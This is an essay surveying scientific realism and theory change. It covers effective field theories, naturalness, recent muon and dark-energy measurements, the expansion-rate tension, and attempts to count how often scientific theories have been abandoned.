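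Rivat suggests calling a description true or false only at a certain scale. Someone who says that a lake's surface is smooth is not making a claim about its molecules, and a physicist who says that a field is continuous could be speaking in the same way. This seems a reasonable reply, and with it the realist gives up little that physicists actually use. Ladyman and Lorenzetti, in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, offer another reply, which combines effective realism with the view that structure is what fundamentally exists.

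Carl Hoefer is more cautious and excludes quantum physics from his realism. One reason he gives, in the volume edited by French and Saatsi, is that physicists expect to replace quantum physics with a theory that includes gravity. But he thinks our knowledge of the core properties of atoms and how they combine is safe. His list of safe knowledge overlaps a good deal with Carroll's everyday world, though he won't commit to the theory Carroll uses to defend it.

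### Theories that nobody has thought of

Laura Ruetsche objects that these results cover only a limited range of theories. The renormalisation group shows that many different high-energy theories look alike at low energies, but all of them belong to one mathematical space, whose members differ only in which terms they contain and how large those terms are. The true theory may lie outside that space. In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), she argues that the sceptical possibilities raised by past failures only "retreat a level", from unknown heavy particles to unknown kinds of theory.

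In her 2025 paper she also questions a step in the explanation of why the unwanted terms fade. To compare terms with different units, physicists multiply each constant by a power of Λ, the highest energy the theory covers. For a term with a constant c and two extra powers of energy, they follow cΛ², which shrinks as they lower Λ even if c stays the same. She asks whether a step taken for convenience can support a conclusion about the world. There seems to be a good answer in this case. The term's effect in an experiment at energy E is roughly cE², so it shrinks at low energies whichever quantity physicists follow. Her point about the space of theories is harder to answer.

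It also fits the historical argument in Stanford's 2006 book. Scientists usually choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Stanford argued that it repeatedly was not. Nineteenth-century biologists, for example, did not consider the account of heredity that their successors accepted, although the evidence they had would have supported it as well. He concluded that scientists today are probably also failing to think of serious alternatives to their theories. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, describes this argument as a combination of two older problems, the pessimistic induction and the worry that different theories can fit the same data.

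Effective theories weaken Stanford's argument as applied to physics, because Carroll does not need to list the alternatives. His bounds cover any deeper theory that meets Weinberg's conditions, including those nobody has thought of. But one of those conditions could still be false. Experimenters have tested quantum mechanics and special relativity very precisely, and *Challenges to Effective Realism* defends effective realism partly by appealing to scientific evidence of this kind. However, mirror symmetry once seemed just as secure, and experiments later showed that it does not always hold.

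If one of the conditions failed, everyday life might not change. If special relativity is only an approximation, it is an extremely good one in every experiment so far, just as Newton's laws were for the planets. Ruetsche and Stanford therefore seem to have a better case against believing the theory's account of what exists than against trusting its low-energy predictions.

The known limits of the Standard Model and general relativity do not settle whether a final theory exists. Hartmann notes in *A theory of everything will never work at all scales* that Weinberg helped create effective field theory but still hoped for a final theory. *Philosophical foundations of effective field theories* (2020), a survey of the debate, finds that effective theories give no convincing reason to abandon that hope or to keep it.

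### The Higgs mass and the vacuum energy

The measured values of the Higgs boson's mass and the energy of empty space are far smaller than the reasoning behind effective theories suggests. By that reasoning, unknown heavy particles should barely affect the added terms, which physicists divide by powers of Λ, but they should strongly affect these two quantities, whose expected values grow with Λ.

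The Higgs boson's mass is 125 GeV. Contributions to the square of this mass are roughly as large as Λ², where Λ is the energy up to which the Standard Model holds. If it holds all the way to the Planck energy, enormous positive and negative contributions must cancel to more than thirty decimal places. No law forbids this, but it would be a strange coincidence. Many physicists therefore expected new particles at energies not far above the Higgs mass, which would make the cancellation unnecessary.

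The vacuum energy is a worse problem. Quantum fields should give empty space an energy density of about Λ⁴. Even with Λ at 10¹¹ eV, well within the tested range, this is about 10⁵⁴ times larger than the value astronomers infer from the expansion of the universe. If Λ is the Planck energy, the factor is more than 10¹²⁰. Unknown physics at very high energies cannot fully explain the mismatch, since it already appears at energies where the Standard Model works. Carroll excludes the vacuum energy from his argument.

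This undermines the general assumption, called *naturalness*, that numerical factors in a theory should be close to 1, but the assumption's record was mixed. In 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the mass of the charm quark a few months before experimenters discovered the particle.

Carroll's conclusion still seems to hold. The puzzling numbers are smaller than expected, and a correction could disturb chemistry only if its multiplying number were many billions of times larger than expected. Experiments also limit many of these numbers without assuming naturalness. The vacuum energy is a better reason to doubt that physicists understand how gravity responds to quantum fields, which matters more for the universe as a whole than for ordinary objects.

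### Neutrinos, muons and collider searches

The discovery that neutrinos have mass shows how an effective theory can absorb a revision. In 1998 physicists at the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan reported that neutrinos change from one kind to another as they travel, which requires at least some of them to have mass. The original Standard Model was therefore wrong. But Weinberg had pointed out in 1979 that the only term with a single power of Λ would give neutrinos a mass of about v²/Λ, where v is 246 GeV, the strength of the Higgs field in empty space. The measurements imply that at least one neutrino has a mass of about 0.05 eV or more, so

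Λ ≈ (246 GeV)² ÷ 0.05 eV ≈ 10¹⁵ GeV.

The tiny neutrino masses thus fit a theory in which the first sign of physics at very high energies appears where the recipe implies it should. The prediction was weak, though, because Weinberg could not calculate Λ beforehand. Neutrinos may instead get their mass from the Higgs field, as electrons do, which would require additional particles that hardly interact with anything. Physicists do not know which explanation is right, but both keep nearly all of the Standard Model, so the change is much smaller than the replacement of Newton's mechanics.

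For two decades the best hint of a more serious failure came from the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. A muon acts as a tiny magnet whose strength depends slightly on every particle that can interact with the muon, including undiscovered ones. In most theories a muon is about 43,000 times more sensitive to heavy new particles than an electron. An experiment at Brookhaven in New York found a value about 3.5 standard deviations from the Standard Model's prediction. A standard deviation measures the expected size of chance errors, and particle physicists usually require five before claiming a discovery. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) reported the first result from a new experiment at Fermilab near Chicago, which agreed with Brookhaven's and was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction.

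*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) then reported Fermilab's final value, which confirmed the earlier measurements. But theorists had revised the prediction. The values below are for the small departure of the muon's magnetism from its simplest predicted value, in units of 10⁻¹¹.

| | Value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
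| Prediction in 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Prediction in 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Average of measurements | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The measurements are more than five standard deviations from the old prediction but only 0.6 from the new one. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) explains the change. The difficult part of the prediction is the effect of quarks and gluons that briefly appear around the muon. Theorists used to calculate this effect from experiments that collide electrons and positrons. In 2021 one group calculated it precisely from the theory of the strong force, using a grid of points in space and time, and others followed. The new prediction, from 2025, relies only on these grid calculations because the collision experiments now disagree with one another.

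So far this looks more like the Moon's orbit in 1750, when the mistake was in the mathematics, than like Mercury's. The new calculations do not use the muon's measured magnetism, so theorists did not simply adjust the prediction to fit. But nobody has explained why most of the collision experiments gave a different answer, and the prediction is still about four times less precise than the measurement, which leaves room for a small effect from new particles.

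The mass of the W boson raised similar doubts about the Standard Model. In 2022, physicists who had reanalysed old Fermilab collisions reported a mass about seven standard deviations above the predicted value. In 2024, a team at CERN measured it almost as precisely and got a result consistent with the prediction.

Since 2012 experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider have also looked for the particles that naturalness had led many theorists to expect, but they have announced no elementary particle beyond those in the Standard Model. In the simplest versions of supersymmetry, the most popular proposal, the gluon's partner would have to be heavier than about 2,000 GeV. Partners that heavy can explain the Higgs mass only with much of the coincidence they were meant to remove.

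These searches are stronger evidence against naturalness than for Carroll's argument, which would also have been compatible with the discovery of new heavy particles. They also don't show at what energy the Standard Model fails. It could fail just beyond the collider's reach or, if the estimate from neutrinos is right, only at energies about a trillion times higher.

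## Dark energy and the standard model of cosmology

Cosmology also has a standard model, and its difficulties are more pressing than those of the standard model of particle physics. It relies on general relativity, but most of the precise tests of that theory cover much smaller distances. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, put the universe's present contents at about 5 per cent ordinary matter, 25 per cent cold dark matter (CDM) and 70 per cent dark energy. "Cold" means that dark matter particles move slowly compared with light. Dark energy makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In the standard model it is constant, so a cubic metre of space always contains the same amount of it, as it would if dark energy were the vacuum energy that quantum theory overestimates so badly. Cosmologists write this constant as Λ (lambda) and call the model ΛCDM, which has only six adjustable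 numbers.

In 1948 Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed the *steady-state theory*, in which the universe expands but always looks the same because new matter keeps appearing. The theory required only about one new hydrogen atom per cubic metre every billion years, too few to detect. But it had no natural explanation for the *cosmic microwave background*, a faint glow from all directions that Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported in 1965. In the Big Bang theory, this glow is light from about 380,000 years after the beginning, when the universe had cooled enough for atoms to form. Most cosmologists discarded the steady-state theory within a few years, though Hoyle defended versions of it until he died in 2001.

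The next big change was milder, because cosmologists kept general relativity. *Dynamical Dark Energy in light of the DESI DR2 Baryonic Acoustic Oscillations* (2025) recounts that by the 1990s, the clustering of galaxies had made a universe containing only matter hard to defend. In 1998 two teams measured distances with Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly equal brightness. The distant ones were too faint, and so too far away, for gravity to be slowing the expansion. Cosmologists responded by bringing back Λ, which Einstein had added to his equations in 1917 to obtain a static universe.

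### The DESI survey

The main evidence that dark energy changes comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona. Its team uses a natural ruler. Before atoms formed, sound waves travelled through the hot mixture of matter and light. The waves stalled when the light escaped, leaving slightly more matter at the distance they had reached. Expansion has since stretched that distance to about 147 megaparsecs, or 480 million light years, and pairs of galaxies are still slightly more likely to be that far apart. The smaller the ruler looks on the sky, the further away the galaxies are:

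distance = length of ruler ÷ angle in radians.

Astronomers use the stretching of a galaxy's light to calculate how much the universe has grown since the light set out. By also measuring the distances to galaxies from many eras, they can reconstruct the history of the expansion.

For DESI's nearest sample, the average distance was 7.94 ± 0.08 times the ruler's length. ΛCDM, fitted to the microwave background, predicts 8.04 ± 0.06. One such difference means little, but *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galactic cores), reports distances 1 to 2 per cent shorter than ΛCDM predicts over a wide range. ΛCDM can fit each kind of measurement separately, but only with different amounts of matter. DESI's distances imply that matter makes up 29.8 per cent of the universe, the microwave background implies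 31.7 per cent, and the supernova samples of the time implied even more.

The mismatch mostly goes away if dark energy can change. How it changes depends on w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If all distances in the universe grow by a factor s, a substance with a fixed w has its density multiplied by

s^(−3(1 + w)).

Matter has w = 0, so doubling all distances cuts its density to an eighth. A constant has w = −1, and its density stays the same. If w is below −1, the density rises as the universe expands. The DESI team let w drift over time according to

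w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. With supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, the best fit was w₀ = −0.752 and w_a = −0.86. Dark energy would then have become denser until a little over four billion years ago, when it was about 13 per cent denser than now, and would have been thinning out ever since.

The table shows how strongly the data favor changing dark energy over a constant, in standard deviations. Every row combines DESI's distances with the microwave background. Most of the revised figures come from *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which merged two of the samples into one of 2,884 supernovae. The last revised figure comes from *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026).

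| Supernova sample | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Union3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Unite (first and third combined) | – | 3.3 |
| No supernovae | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The revisions corrected the calibration of telescopes and the estimated masses of the galaxies where the supernovae exploded. The supernova samples now agree much better with one another. The preference for dark energy that changes over time has survived, but it is well short of the usual threshold of five standard deviations. Lahav and Shah equate 3.2 standard deviations with evidence that favours changing dark energy by 5 to 1. Someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance beforehand should now give it about 36 per cent.

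### Whether the measurements are wrong

Supernovae are the most likely source of error, because the test compares nearby explosions with distant ones observed with different telescopes. Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, argues that the brightnesses have to match to about 0.01 magnitudes, or 1 per cent. *Evolving dark energy after DESI* (2026) reports that the preference for evolving dark energy in DESI's first-year data weakened substantially without the supernovae nearer than about 1.3 billion light years. Recalibration also moved the Dark Energy Survey's results by about twice the error its team had allowed for.

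In 2025, Son and colleagues made the more drastic claim that the brightness of supernovae depends so strongly on the age of their parent stars that the expansion may not be accelerating. Lahav and Shah think detailed analysis of the data does not support this, and CP24's *Yes, the universe’s expansion is still accelerating, researchers say* (2026) describes a new study that confirmed the acceleration.

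Errors in the supernova data can't be the whole explanation, since some preference remains when those data are left out. To account for the preference, DESI's own distances would all have to be off by about 1.5 per cent in the same direction, which is six to ten times the team's estimate of its possible errors.

The remaining possible source of the preference for changing dark energy is the microwave background data. When Efstathiou fits only DESI's distances and the Unite supernovae, the preference falls to 1.6 standard deviations. He argues that all the measurements would agree if the density of matter were about 2 per cent lower than the microwave background suggests, a shift of about two standard deviations. One possible cause is an error in the *optical depth*, a measure of how much of the background's light scattered off electrons after the first stars formed. The Planck satellite's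 data give about 0.06. A value above 0.07 would make a cosmological constant preferable, and an analysis without Planck's large-scale data gives 0.078 ± 0.013.

Efstathiou concludes that there is no compelling case for abandoning ΛCDM. His explanation is plausible, but he concedes that a much higher optical depth is hard to reconcile with the simulations used to check Planck's measurement. Measurements of neutrino mass don't settle the matter either. Laboratory experiments imply that the three neutrino masses total at least 0.058 eV, while the cosmological data imply a total below 0.048 eV if dark energy is constant. Letting dark energy change raises that limit to about 0.13 eV, but a higher optical depth would also remove most of the conflict.

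Lahav and Shah also point to a coincidence that favours the cosmological constant. Fits that assume w never changes give −0.97 ± 0.02, close to the constant's value of −1. If dark energy does change, w must have been below −1 for a time and then above it, with an average almost exactly equal to −1. The distance to the microwave background partly accounts for this result, but fits without the background data give −0.96 ± 0.03.

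### The expansion rate

Cosmologists also disagree about how fast the universe is expanding now. They state the rate in kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years), so at a rate of 70, a galaxy one megaparsec further away recedes 70 kilometres per second faster. The microwave background, interpreted with ΛCDM, gives 67.1 ± 0.5. The SH0ES team gets about 73, according to Aarhus Cosmology's *The H0 Advent Calendar* (2026). The team uses geometric measurements of nearby distances to calibrate Cepheids (stars whose pulses reveal their true brightness), then uses the Cepheids to calibrate supernovae.

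If the lower rate is right, SH0ES has underestimated distances by about 8 per cent and the true brightness of supernovae by about 0.18 magnitudes. The brightness error would be more than six times the uncertainty the team states, and nearly twenty times the mismatch that matters for dark energy. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have confirmed the team's Cepheid distances. But Wendy Freedman's group measured a rate of about 70 using other kinds of stars, so an error in the calibration is still possible.

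An error in the microwave background measurements is a less promising explanation, because DESI's distances give a similar expansion rate without them. Combined with the amounts of light elements that formed in the universe's first minutes, those distances give 68.5 ± 0.6, which is 4.5 standard deviations below the SH0ES value. *TDCOSMO 2026* (Wong 2026) reports a third method, which uses galaxies whose gravity splits the light of a more distant quasar into several images. When the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times, and the delays give distances. Eleven quasars give a rate of 71.1, with an uncertainty of about 2.4, which is too large to settle the dispute.

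The two low values share an assumption about the length of the ruler. DESI's distances fix only a product:

(expansion rate ÷ 100) × length of ruler = 101.5 megaparsecs.

An expansion rate of 73 would require a ruler 139 megaparsecs long instead of about 147. Theorists can shorten the ruler by adding *early dark energy*, which would have made the universe expand faster before atoms formed, leaving sound waves less time to travel. Cosmologists have so far found no sign of it in the microwave background.

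The changing dark energy that DESI favours does not help, because it lowers the expansion rate to about 66.7. Lahav and Shah add that solving DESI's own puzzle would require a ruler about 2 per cent longer, not shorter. Early dark energy would also alter other numbers, so the two problems may not need strictly opposite solutions, but expecting one new ingredient to solve both would be optimistic.

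### A value, a component or the theory of gravity

The proposed remedies would revise ΛCDM by very different amounts.

| Proposal | What it changes | What would help decide |
|---|---|---|
| Higher optical depth | A value | The LiteBIRD satellite, due for launch in 2032 |
| Slightly curved space | A value | Supernovae, which already count against it |
| A new field instead of a constant | A component | Whether w was ever below −1, which the simplest fields do not allow |
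| Dark energy that interacts with dark matter | Two components | How galaxies and clusters formed |
| Early dark energy | An added component | Finer measurements of the microwave background |
| Modified gravity | The theory of gravity | How fast matter clumped together |

If only a value in the model changed, no theory would be replaced. If a component changed, cosmologists would discard the cosmological constant but keep general relativity and most of their account of the universe's history. General relativity would become a limited theory, as Newton's did, only if the theory of gravity itself changed. Le Verrier faced a similar choice between unseen matter and a change to the theory of gravity. Unseen matter explained the anomaly in Uranus's orbit, but explaining Mercury's took general relativity.

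Distance measurements alone cannot distinguish a new component of the universe from a new law of gravity, because theorists can construct either one to produce the same expansion. *Model-independent parameters from DESI DR1 LRG2 with an explicitly varying power-spectrum shape* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the growth of structure as well. In general relativity, if dark energy is spread smoothly, the expansion history determines how quickly matter gathers into clusters, so a mismatch between the measured expansion and growth would point to a different law of gravity.

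Einstein put the cosmological constant, Λ, on the side of his equation that describes the curvature of space and time, but on the other side the same term is a form of energy. The choice between these descriptions is partly a matter of convention. In *Cosmology as Representation*, Profumo (2026) argues that the success of ΛCDM does not establish what dark matter and dark energy are, and compares them to caloric and the ether. This seems right about dark energy, since nearly everything cosmologists know about it comes from its effect on the expansion of the universe. For the same reason, cosmologists would have less to give up if dark energy were replaced than the physicists who believed in a rigid ether did.

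More data from DESI alone will probably not settle whether dark energy changes, but more supernovae could. The Rubin Observatory in Chile should help astronomers find about a hundred times as many as they have so far. Lahav and Shah expect that the larger sample could raise the preference for changing dark energy to five standard deviations after about three years, if the best-fit values stay the same and calibration improves as fast as the sample grows.

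A few physicists would drop dark matter and dark energy. Rajendra Gupta's model replaces them with changing constants of nature and light that loses energy as it travels, which makes the universe 26.7 billion years old. According to the University of Ottawa's *Theory predicting an older Universe without dark matter or dark energy*, Gupta and a colleague found that the model matches the amounts of light elements and the rotation of 175 galaxies. They have not yet published a test against the microwave background, the most demanding test, so the model is not yet a serious rival to ΛCDM.

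### What physicists believe

Specialists disagree about how to read the evidence. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. Lahav and Shah, who belong to both the DESI and Dark Energy Survey teams, judge the case "not proven".

Surveys of opinion are few and small. In 2024 the cosmologist Niayesh Afshordi and two colleagues surveyed participants at a conference on black holes in Copenhagen, and 85 of 151 replied. Of these, 68 per cent took "Big Bang" to mean that the universe evolved from a hot, dense state, rather than that time had an absolute beginning. IFLScience's *68 Percent Of Physicists Agree That The Big Bang Does Not Necessarily* (2026) gives the same percentage for physicists who agree that the Big Bang need not mark the beginning of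 time. In the Copenhagen survey, the cosmological constant was the most popular explanation of dark energy but fell short of a majority, even before DESI's 2025 results.

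## Counting how often theories have been replaced

To judge whether cosmologists will keep ΛCDM, it helps to know how often scientists have given up comparable theories. Most writers on the pessimistic meta-induction have relied on a handful of famous cases, but a few have tried to count. Their answers range from six failures for every lasting success to about one idea in thirteen abandoned, mainly because they counted different things.

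### Laudan's list and its successors

Laudan listed twelve theories that he thought had been successful although they named things that do not exist:

- the crystal spheres that carried the planets
- the four humours
- streams of fine matter as the cause of static electricity
- a geology built around Noah's flood
- phlogiston
- caloric
- heat as a vibration
- vital forces in living things
- the ether of light
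- the ether of electromagnetism
- circular inertia, the idea that bodies naturally keep moving in circles
- spontaneous generation, the growth of living things from dead matter

He added that for every highly successful theory whose terms refer, one could find half a dozen once successful theories whose terms do not. At that ratio, 86 per cent of these theories would be failures. But he introduced the ratio with "I daresay" and did not count anything. Earlier in the paper he wrote that a proper test would need "extensive sifting of the historical record", which he could not do there. The comparison is also uneven, because he required only the theories that lasted to be *highly* successful. His list also includes both the caloric theory and its rival, the vibration theory, at least one of which had to be wrong.

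Few of the twelve theories on the list made novel predictions. Vickers, in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, writes that realists can dismiss most of the list for this reason. The cases that philosophers still debate are phlogiston, caloric and the ether of light.

In 2002 Timothy Lyons drew up a better list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. His thirteen theories include those three, along with Newtonian mechanics, John Dalton's atomic theory, Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic law, August Kekulé's ring-shaped benzene molecule and Bohr's atom. Vickers extended the list to twenty in 2013, though he left out six of Lyons's cases that he thought less significant. His list includes Bohr's helium lines, Sommerfeld's formula and the steady-state theory. The table gives five of the list's less familiar predictions.

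| Rejected idea | Correct prediction |
|---|---|
| Metals contain phlogiston | Heating a calx (a metal's oxide) in hydrogen turns it into metal |
| A force from the turning Sun sweeps the planets around | The Sun rotates, in the same direction as the planets |
| A vital force steers an embryo towards its final form | Human embryos go through a stage with gill slits |
| The planets' distances follow a simple doubling rule | The distance of Uranus, to within 2 per cent |
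| Empty space is an infinite sea of particles, and positrons are holes in it | Positrons exist |

The doubling rule is the Titius–Bode law of the 1760s. If the Earth's distance from the Sun is 10, the distances of the planets beyond Mercury are

4 + 3 × 2ⁿ,

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on. With n = 6 the rule gives 196, and when Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 its distance turned out to be 192. For Neptune the rule gives 388, but the true figure is 301. A rule with no known mechanism behind it thus made one excellent novel prediction and then failed badly.

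Vickers also includes Immanuel Velikovsky, who correctly predicted in 1950 that the surface of Venus is hot, when most scientists expected it to be cold. He predicted this because he believed Jupiter had thrown Venus out as a comet that nearly hit the Earth a few thousand years ago. Vickers concludes that a prediction has to be impressive as well as novel, and this one was so vague that any temperature above about 50°C would have counted as a success.

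The newer lists are much better tests of realism than Laudan's, because a realist has to respond to every case, but they are no better for measuring how often theories are replaced. Lyons and Vickers looked for theories that had failed, and neither made a matching list of theories that predicted something new and lasted, so a failure rate can't be calculated from their lists.

### Mizrahi's random samples

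The philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to solve this problem by sampling theories at random. In 2013 he collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and picked 40 with a random number generator. Scientists still accepted 29 of these theories, had abandoned 6 and were debating 5.

Three years later, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi searched for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit" (something whose existence a theory assumes) in Oxford dictionaries of chemistry and physics and in a companion to the history of modern science. He found 1,046 entries and again picked 40.

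| Status | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | Electrons, atom, enzyme, cell, photon, quarks |
| Abandoned | 3 | Ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | Superstrings, supermembrane, preons, multiverse, jumping genes |

Chance alone cannot explain the gap between this result and Laudan's, even though the sample is small. If 3 of the 40 entries are abandoned ideas, the share among all 1,046 is probably between 2 and 20 per cent, far below Laudan's 86 per cent.

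The choice of books is a bigger problem. Mizrahi notes that the dictionaries do have entries on discarded ideas such as caloric and phlogiston, but modern chemistry dictionaries mostly cover things that chemists still use. It would be fairer to sample an old reference work and see how many of its entries have lasted. Maxwell wrote the article on the ether for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in 1878, and anyone sampling the encyclopaedia then would have counted the ether as accepted.

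The entries are also the wrong unit for judging frameworks. Physicists have believed in electrons since the 1890s, but since then they have given up Lorentz's ether theory of the electron and Bohr's orbits. Mizrahi's method counts the electron as one success and leaves out both replacements. It can also count a single success many times. About twenty of his 32 accepted entries, including ions, isotopes and covalent bonds, depend on the atomic theory of matter and would all be in doubt if that theory were wrong. Two of them, mesomerism and resonance, are names for the same idea.

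Some of the sorting is doubtful too, but these errors make his result look less optimistic than it should. Biologists no longer debate jumping genes, whose discovery won Barbara McClintock a Nobel Prize in 1983. Embryologists still accept epigenesis in the sense that an embryo's organs form gradually rather than being there in miniature from the start.

Mizrahi also searched scientific journals for the word "posit". He found 32 things that scientists currently accept in fifty results from the life sciences, and 42 in fifty results from physics. He compared these totals with the twelve entries on Laudan's list. This comparison is weak, because Laudan could have stopped at any number, and articles published since 1982 are mostly about things that scientists still believe in. The physics total even includes the "branching worlds" of the many-worlds interpretation.

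His samples count against the idea that nearly everything scientists name is eventually discarded, as phlogiston was, but they are little help in predicting how long a framework like general relativity will last.

### The growth of science

Fahrbach argues that pessimists have looked at the wrong period. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles. Scientists had published about 3 million articles by 1915 and between 60 and 80 million by 2010, so no more than 5 per cent of the work was done before 1915. In *How the Growth of Science Ended Theory Change* (Fahrbach 2009), he puts the share since 1950 at 80 per cent or more. The figure follows from the rate of growth. If the number of articles doubles every d years, the share that appeared in the last y years is

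1 − 1/2^(y/d).

With a doubling time of 20 years, the last 60 years account for 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 per cent.

Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, and their basic theories of light stopped changing before the 1930s. Fahrbach proposes redrawing the timeline of science so that the length of each period matches the amount of work done in it. On this timeline, the famous replacements cluster near the beginning, and a long period of stability follows. His examples of theories that have lasted include evolution, the 92 natural elements, E = mc² and the billions of galaxies. He thinks antirealists would struggle to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted in the last 50 to 80 years and then abandoned.

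Three cases from that period have already come up: fixed continents, mirror symmetry and the belief that acid and stress cause most ulcers. Fahrbach can accept an exception or two, and he can say that some of these theories were not among the most successful. But he admits that he has no precise measure of success, and without one it is easy to judge a theory less successful only after it has failed. His best answer comes from the fields on Laudan's list, which Laudan picked because theories had failed there. Fahrbach finds that the present theories of combustion, heat, static electricity and planetary motion in those fields have been stable for decades.

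Brad Wray replied in 2013 that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. The formula contains no dates, so as long as the growth rate is steady, scientists in any year can say that seven-eighths of all scientific work was done in the previous sixty years. In 1950 they could have said it about the period since 1890, and in 1890 about the period since 1830.

A scientist who used the argument in 1890 to defend the best theories of the day would have been right about evolution, the periodic table, the conservation of energy and the role of germs in disease, but wrong about absolute time, the ether and indivisible atoms. In 1950 the argument would have worked well for quantum mechanics and general relativity, which physicists still use, but badly for the view that continents don't move. Its record is therefore mixed, and worst for the physics of 1890.

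The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that Wray treats science as always equally far from the truth. Scientists in every period may expect their theories to last, but some have better grounds than others, and general relativity is surely safer than Aristotle's crystal spheres. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how safe general relativity is. In 1890 Newton's theory was also far nearer the truth than Aristotle's, and physicists replaced it 25 years later. Getting nearer the truth may do more to limit what scientists lose in the next replacement than to prevent one.

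Gerald Doppelt argues that the best current theories differ in kind from earlier ones. They meet a standard of success that no earlier theory could have met, he says, because earlier scientists knew about fewer of the phenomena. A pessimist can say that each generation has raised the standard and the next will raise it again. Doppelt replies that standards change more slowly than theories do. He still has to explain why theories that met the lower standards made novel predictions, and the natural explanation is that they were partly true.

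Florian Müller doubts that the number of articles is a good measure, because scientists can usually establish the basic results of a field quickly, while progress in an advanced field takes far more work. If each doubling of the number of articles improves the evidence by the same amount, every 20-year period would count equally, since the number doubles about every 20 years. Fahrbach's new timeline would then turn back into an ordinary calendar. The sixty years to 2010 would make up about a sixth of the record since the first scientific journals appeared in 1665, instead of seven-eighths.

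The truth is probably somewhere in between. Physicists have tested general relativity far more severely since 1950 than before, but that testing hasn't grown in proportion to the tens of millions of articles scientists have published on other subjects. Recent theories have also had less time to fail. A theory from 1990 is only 36 years old, while Newton's theory of gravity lasted 228 years before it was replaced.

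### Success and the base rate

Even a perfect count would leave a gap in the argument, as Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, pointed out. In the earlier illustration of his point, 1 theory in 50 is true, all true theories succeed and 5 per cent of false ones do. The probability that a successful theory is true is then

0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29.

Here, success raises the probability that a theory is true from 2 per cent to 29 per cent. The number of successful theories that have failed is not enough alone to show whether success is a poor test of truth or true theories are rare. The test is the same throughout the table, and only the *base rate*, the share of all theories that are true, changes.

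| Share of all theories that are true | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 121 | 14 per cent |
| 1 in 50 | 29 per cent |
| 1 in 6 | 80 per cent |
| 1 in 2 | 95 per cent |

The top row matches Laudan's ratio of six failures to one success. The third row matches Mizrahi's sample, if we treat his accepted entries as true. Both could therefore be right about their numbers even if success is an equally good sign of truth in both cases.

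Lewis suggested that historians instead take a random sample of theories now known to be false and count how many of them were successful. That would give the 5 per cent figure directly, and a high result would count against realism. But such a sample is hard to draw because, as Saatsi objected, nobody can say which failed proposals belong in the pool.

In 2004, P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender made the same criticism of Putnam's miracle argument, which also ignores the base rate. They concluded that neither side can win by arguing about science as a whole, and that philosophers should instead argue about the evidence for particular things, such as atoms.

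Evidence about a particular theory can overcome a low base rate. With the numbers above, a second independent success of the same quality would raise the probability that the theory is true from 29 to 89 per cent, and a third would raise it to more than 99. But repeated successes are often not independent. For example, the early tests of Newton's law of gravity were too coarse to reveal its error. The twentieth test added little evidence that the law was exactly true, although each one supported the claim that it was a good approximation.

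### Whether one count can cover all of science

A single total can also mislead because one field may account for most of the replacements, as in Marc Lange's example of a board of directors on which one seat keeps changing hands. Suppose that science has ten fields. Nine have kept the same theory from the start, and the tenth has replaced its theory thirty times. Scientists have then accepted 40 theories and rejected 30 of them, or three-quarters. Yet if the ten present theories are true, nine of the ten theories accepted at any moment in the past were true.

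Lange therefore thought that a sound argument for pessimism about current theories needs the stronger premise that, at most times in the past, most theories then accepted were false. Nobody has shown this, and doing so would be much harder than showing that many theories have failed.

Saatsi, in *On The Pessimistic Induction & Two Fallacies*, grants that Lange's point holds for forecasts of when theories will be replaced, but denies that a long life makes a theory more likely to be true. To show that it does, realists would have to argue that truth best explains why a theory is both successful and long-lived, and he knew of no one at the time who had worked out this argument. Fahrbach's paper can be read as an attempt to supply it, since he takes survival under heavy testing as the sign of truth. That makes more sense than counting years, because a theory that nobody tests can last indefinitely.

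Norton (2026), in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, rejects any attempt to generalise from past failures. He draws on Elay Shech, who looked for some fact that would justify an inference from old theories to present ones, such as a common method, a common style of explanation or something about scientists themselves. Shech found that all of these vary too much between fields and periods. The objection also applies to optimists such as Mizrahi, who needs a reason to think that entries from a few reference books represent all theories.

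Norton's main complaint, taken from Psillos, is that pessimists ignore the evidence for current theories. He thinks it would be absurd for a chemist to doubt the oxygen theory of burning because the phlogiston theory failed. Past failures are at most a reason to examine the present evidence more carefully. He adds that the pessimists' argument undermines itself because it uses an induction from history to attack the far better inductions of the best sciences.

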